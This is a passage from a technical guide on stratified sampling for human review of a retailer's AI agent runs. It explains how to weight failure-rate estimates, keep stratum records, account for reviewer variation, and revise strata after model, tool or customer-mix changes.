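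Weighting each group by its size can change an estimate substantially. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of papers about AI benchmarks, includes a check on papers that its automatic screening had rejected. The author read 200 of 980,323 papers in one pool, 100 of 25,079 in another and 50 of 131,525 in a third, and found one paper that belonged in the survey. That is 0.29% of the 350 papers read. But the paper came from the smallest pool, where it represents about 251 papers, so the estimate weighted by pool size is 0.02% of the total. The author kept the pool sizes and selection probabilities and warned that any estimate for the whole collection would need them.

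*RealCompanion* records the group each message was sampled from and deliberately never recalculates it, so anyone can compare that original grouping with what the researchers later found. The retailer can likewise keep a run's original stratum unchanged and store a corrected label in a separate column.

Instead of saving each selection probability, a team can save the information needed to recalculate it. *APS* (2026), a method for simulating large populations with AI agents, does this by logging the round, the stratum, the number of selections and the random seeds. Its correction can produce negative shares, which the software sets to zero before rescaling the rest. It also stores the original shares, because only those are guaranteed to be unbiased. A team that corrects a grader's average with human reviews can get a negative failure rate in the same way, and should also keep that negative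 figure for its long-term average.

The choice of reviewer may affect the estimate more than any detail of how the sample is drawn. In Koomullil's study, switching from one human reader to another moved the estimated research total by up to $3.93 billion, 2.7 times the width of the sampling interval, even though all the readers followed the same written instructions.

### When to revise the strata

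The sizes of the strata change every week, so the program should recount them weekly. The division of reviews among the strata can usually stay the same for about a month. The program should recheck the rules that define the strata when the model, the tools or the users change.

After a model change, old failure rates may no longer apply, and a confidence cut-off may select different runs. The team should move toward proportional allocation for a few weeks, which mostly means reading more plain runs. If the update arrives midweek, the team should split that week's list of runs at the time of release and sample each part separately, because a single sample would average the results of two different agents.

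A new tool can create risks that the existing rules don't cover. If the retailer lets its agent issue store credit, every run that does so should count as high-consequence until reviewers have read enough of them to judge the risk. The team should also check whether the new tool adds routine calls that push ordinary runs over the limit for "tool-heavy".

New users can change the overall failure rate even if the agent does no worse in any stratum. Suppose the retailer takes on business customers, and high-consequence runs rise from 500 to 1,000 a week while plain runs fall to 6,500. If each stratum's failure rate stays the same, weekly failures rise from 320 to 415, and the overall rate rises from 3.2% to 4.15%. The higher rate is real, but retraining the agent would be the wrong response to a change in its workload. Weighting the new failure rates by the old strata sizes gives 3.2% again,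 which shows that only the mix of runs has changed.

When Pinterest updates the model behind its risk scores, it runs the measurement with both the old and new versions and checks that the estimates agree within their uncertainty. A new score should change the width of the interval but not the rate. This test is much weaker for the retailer, because with 200 reviews under each set of rules, the two estimates could differ by three percentage points by chance. The retailer can learn more by applying both sets of rules to the same 10,000 runs, counting how many change stratum, and reading a few dozen of those to see whether the move makes sense. The overall rate remains comparable across the change, but the rates within strata don't, because the same stratum names now refer to different sets of runs.
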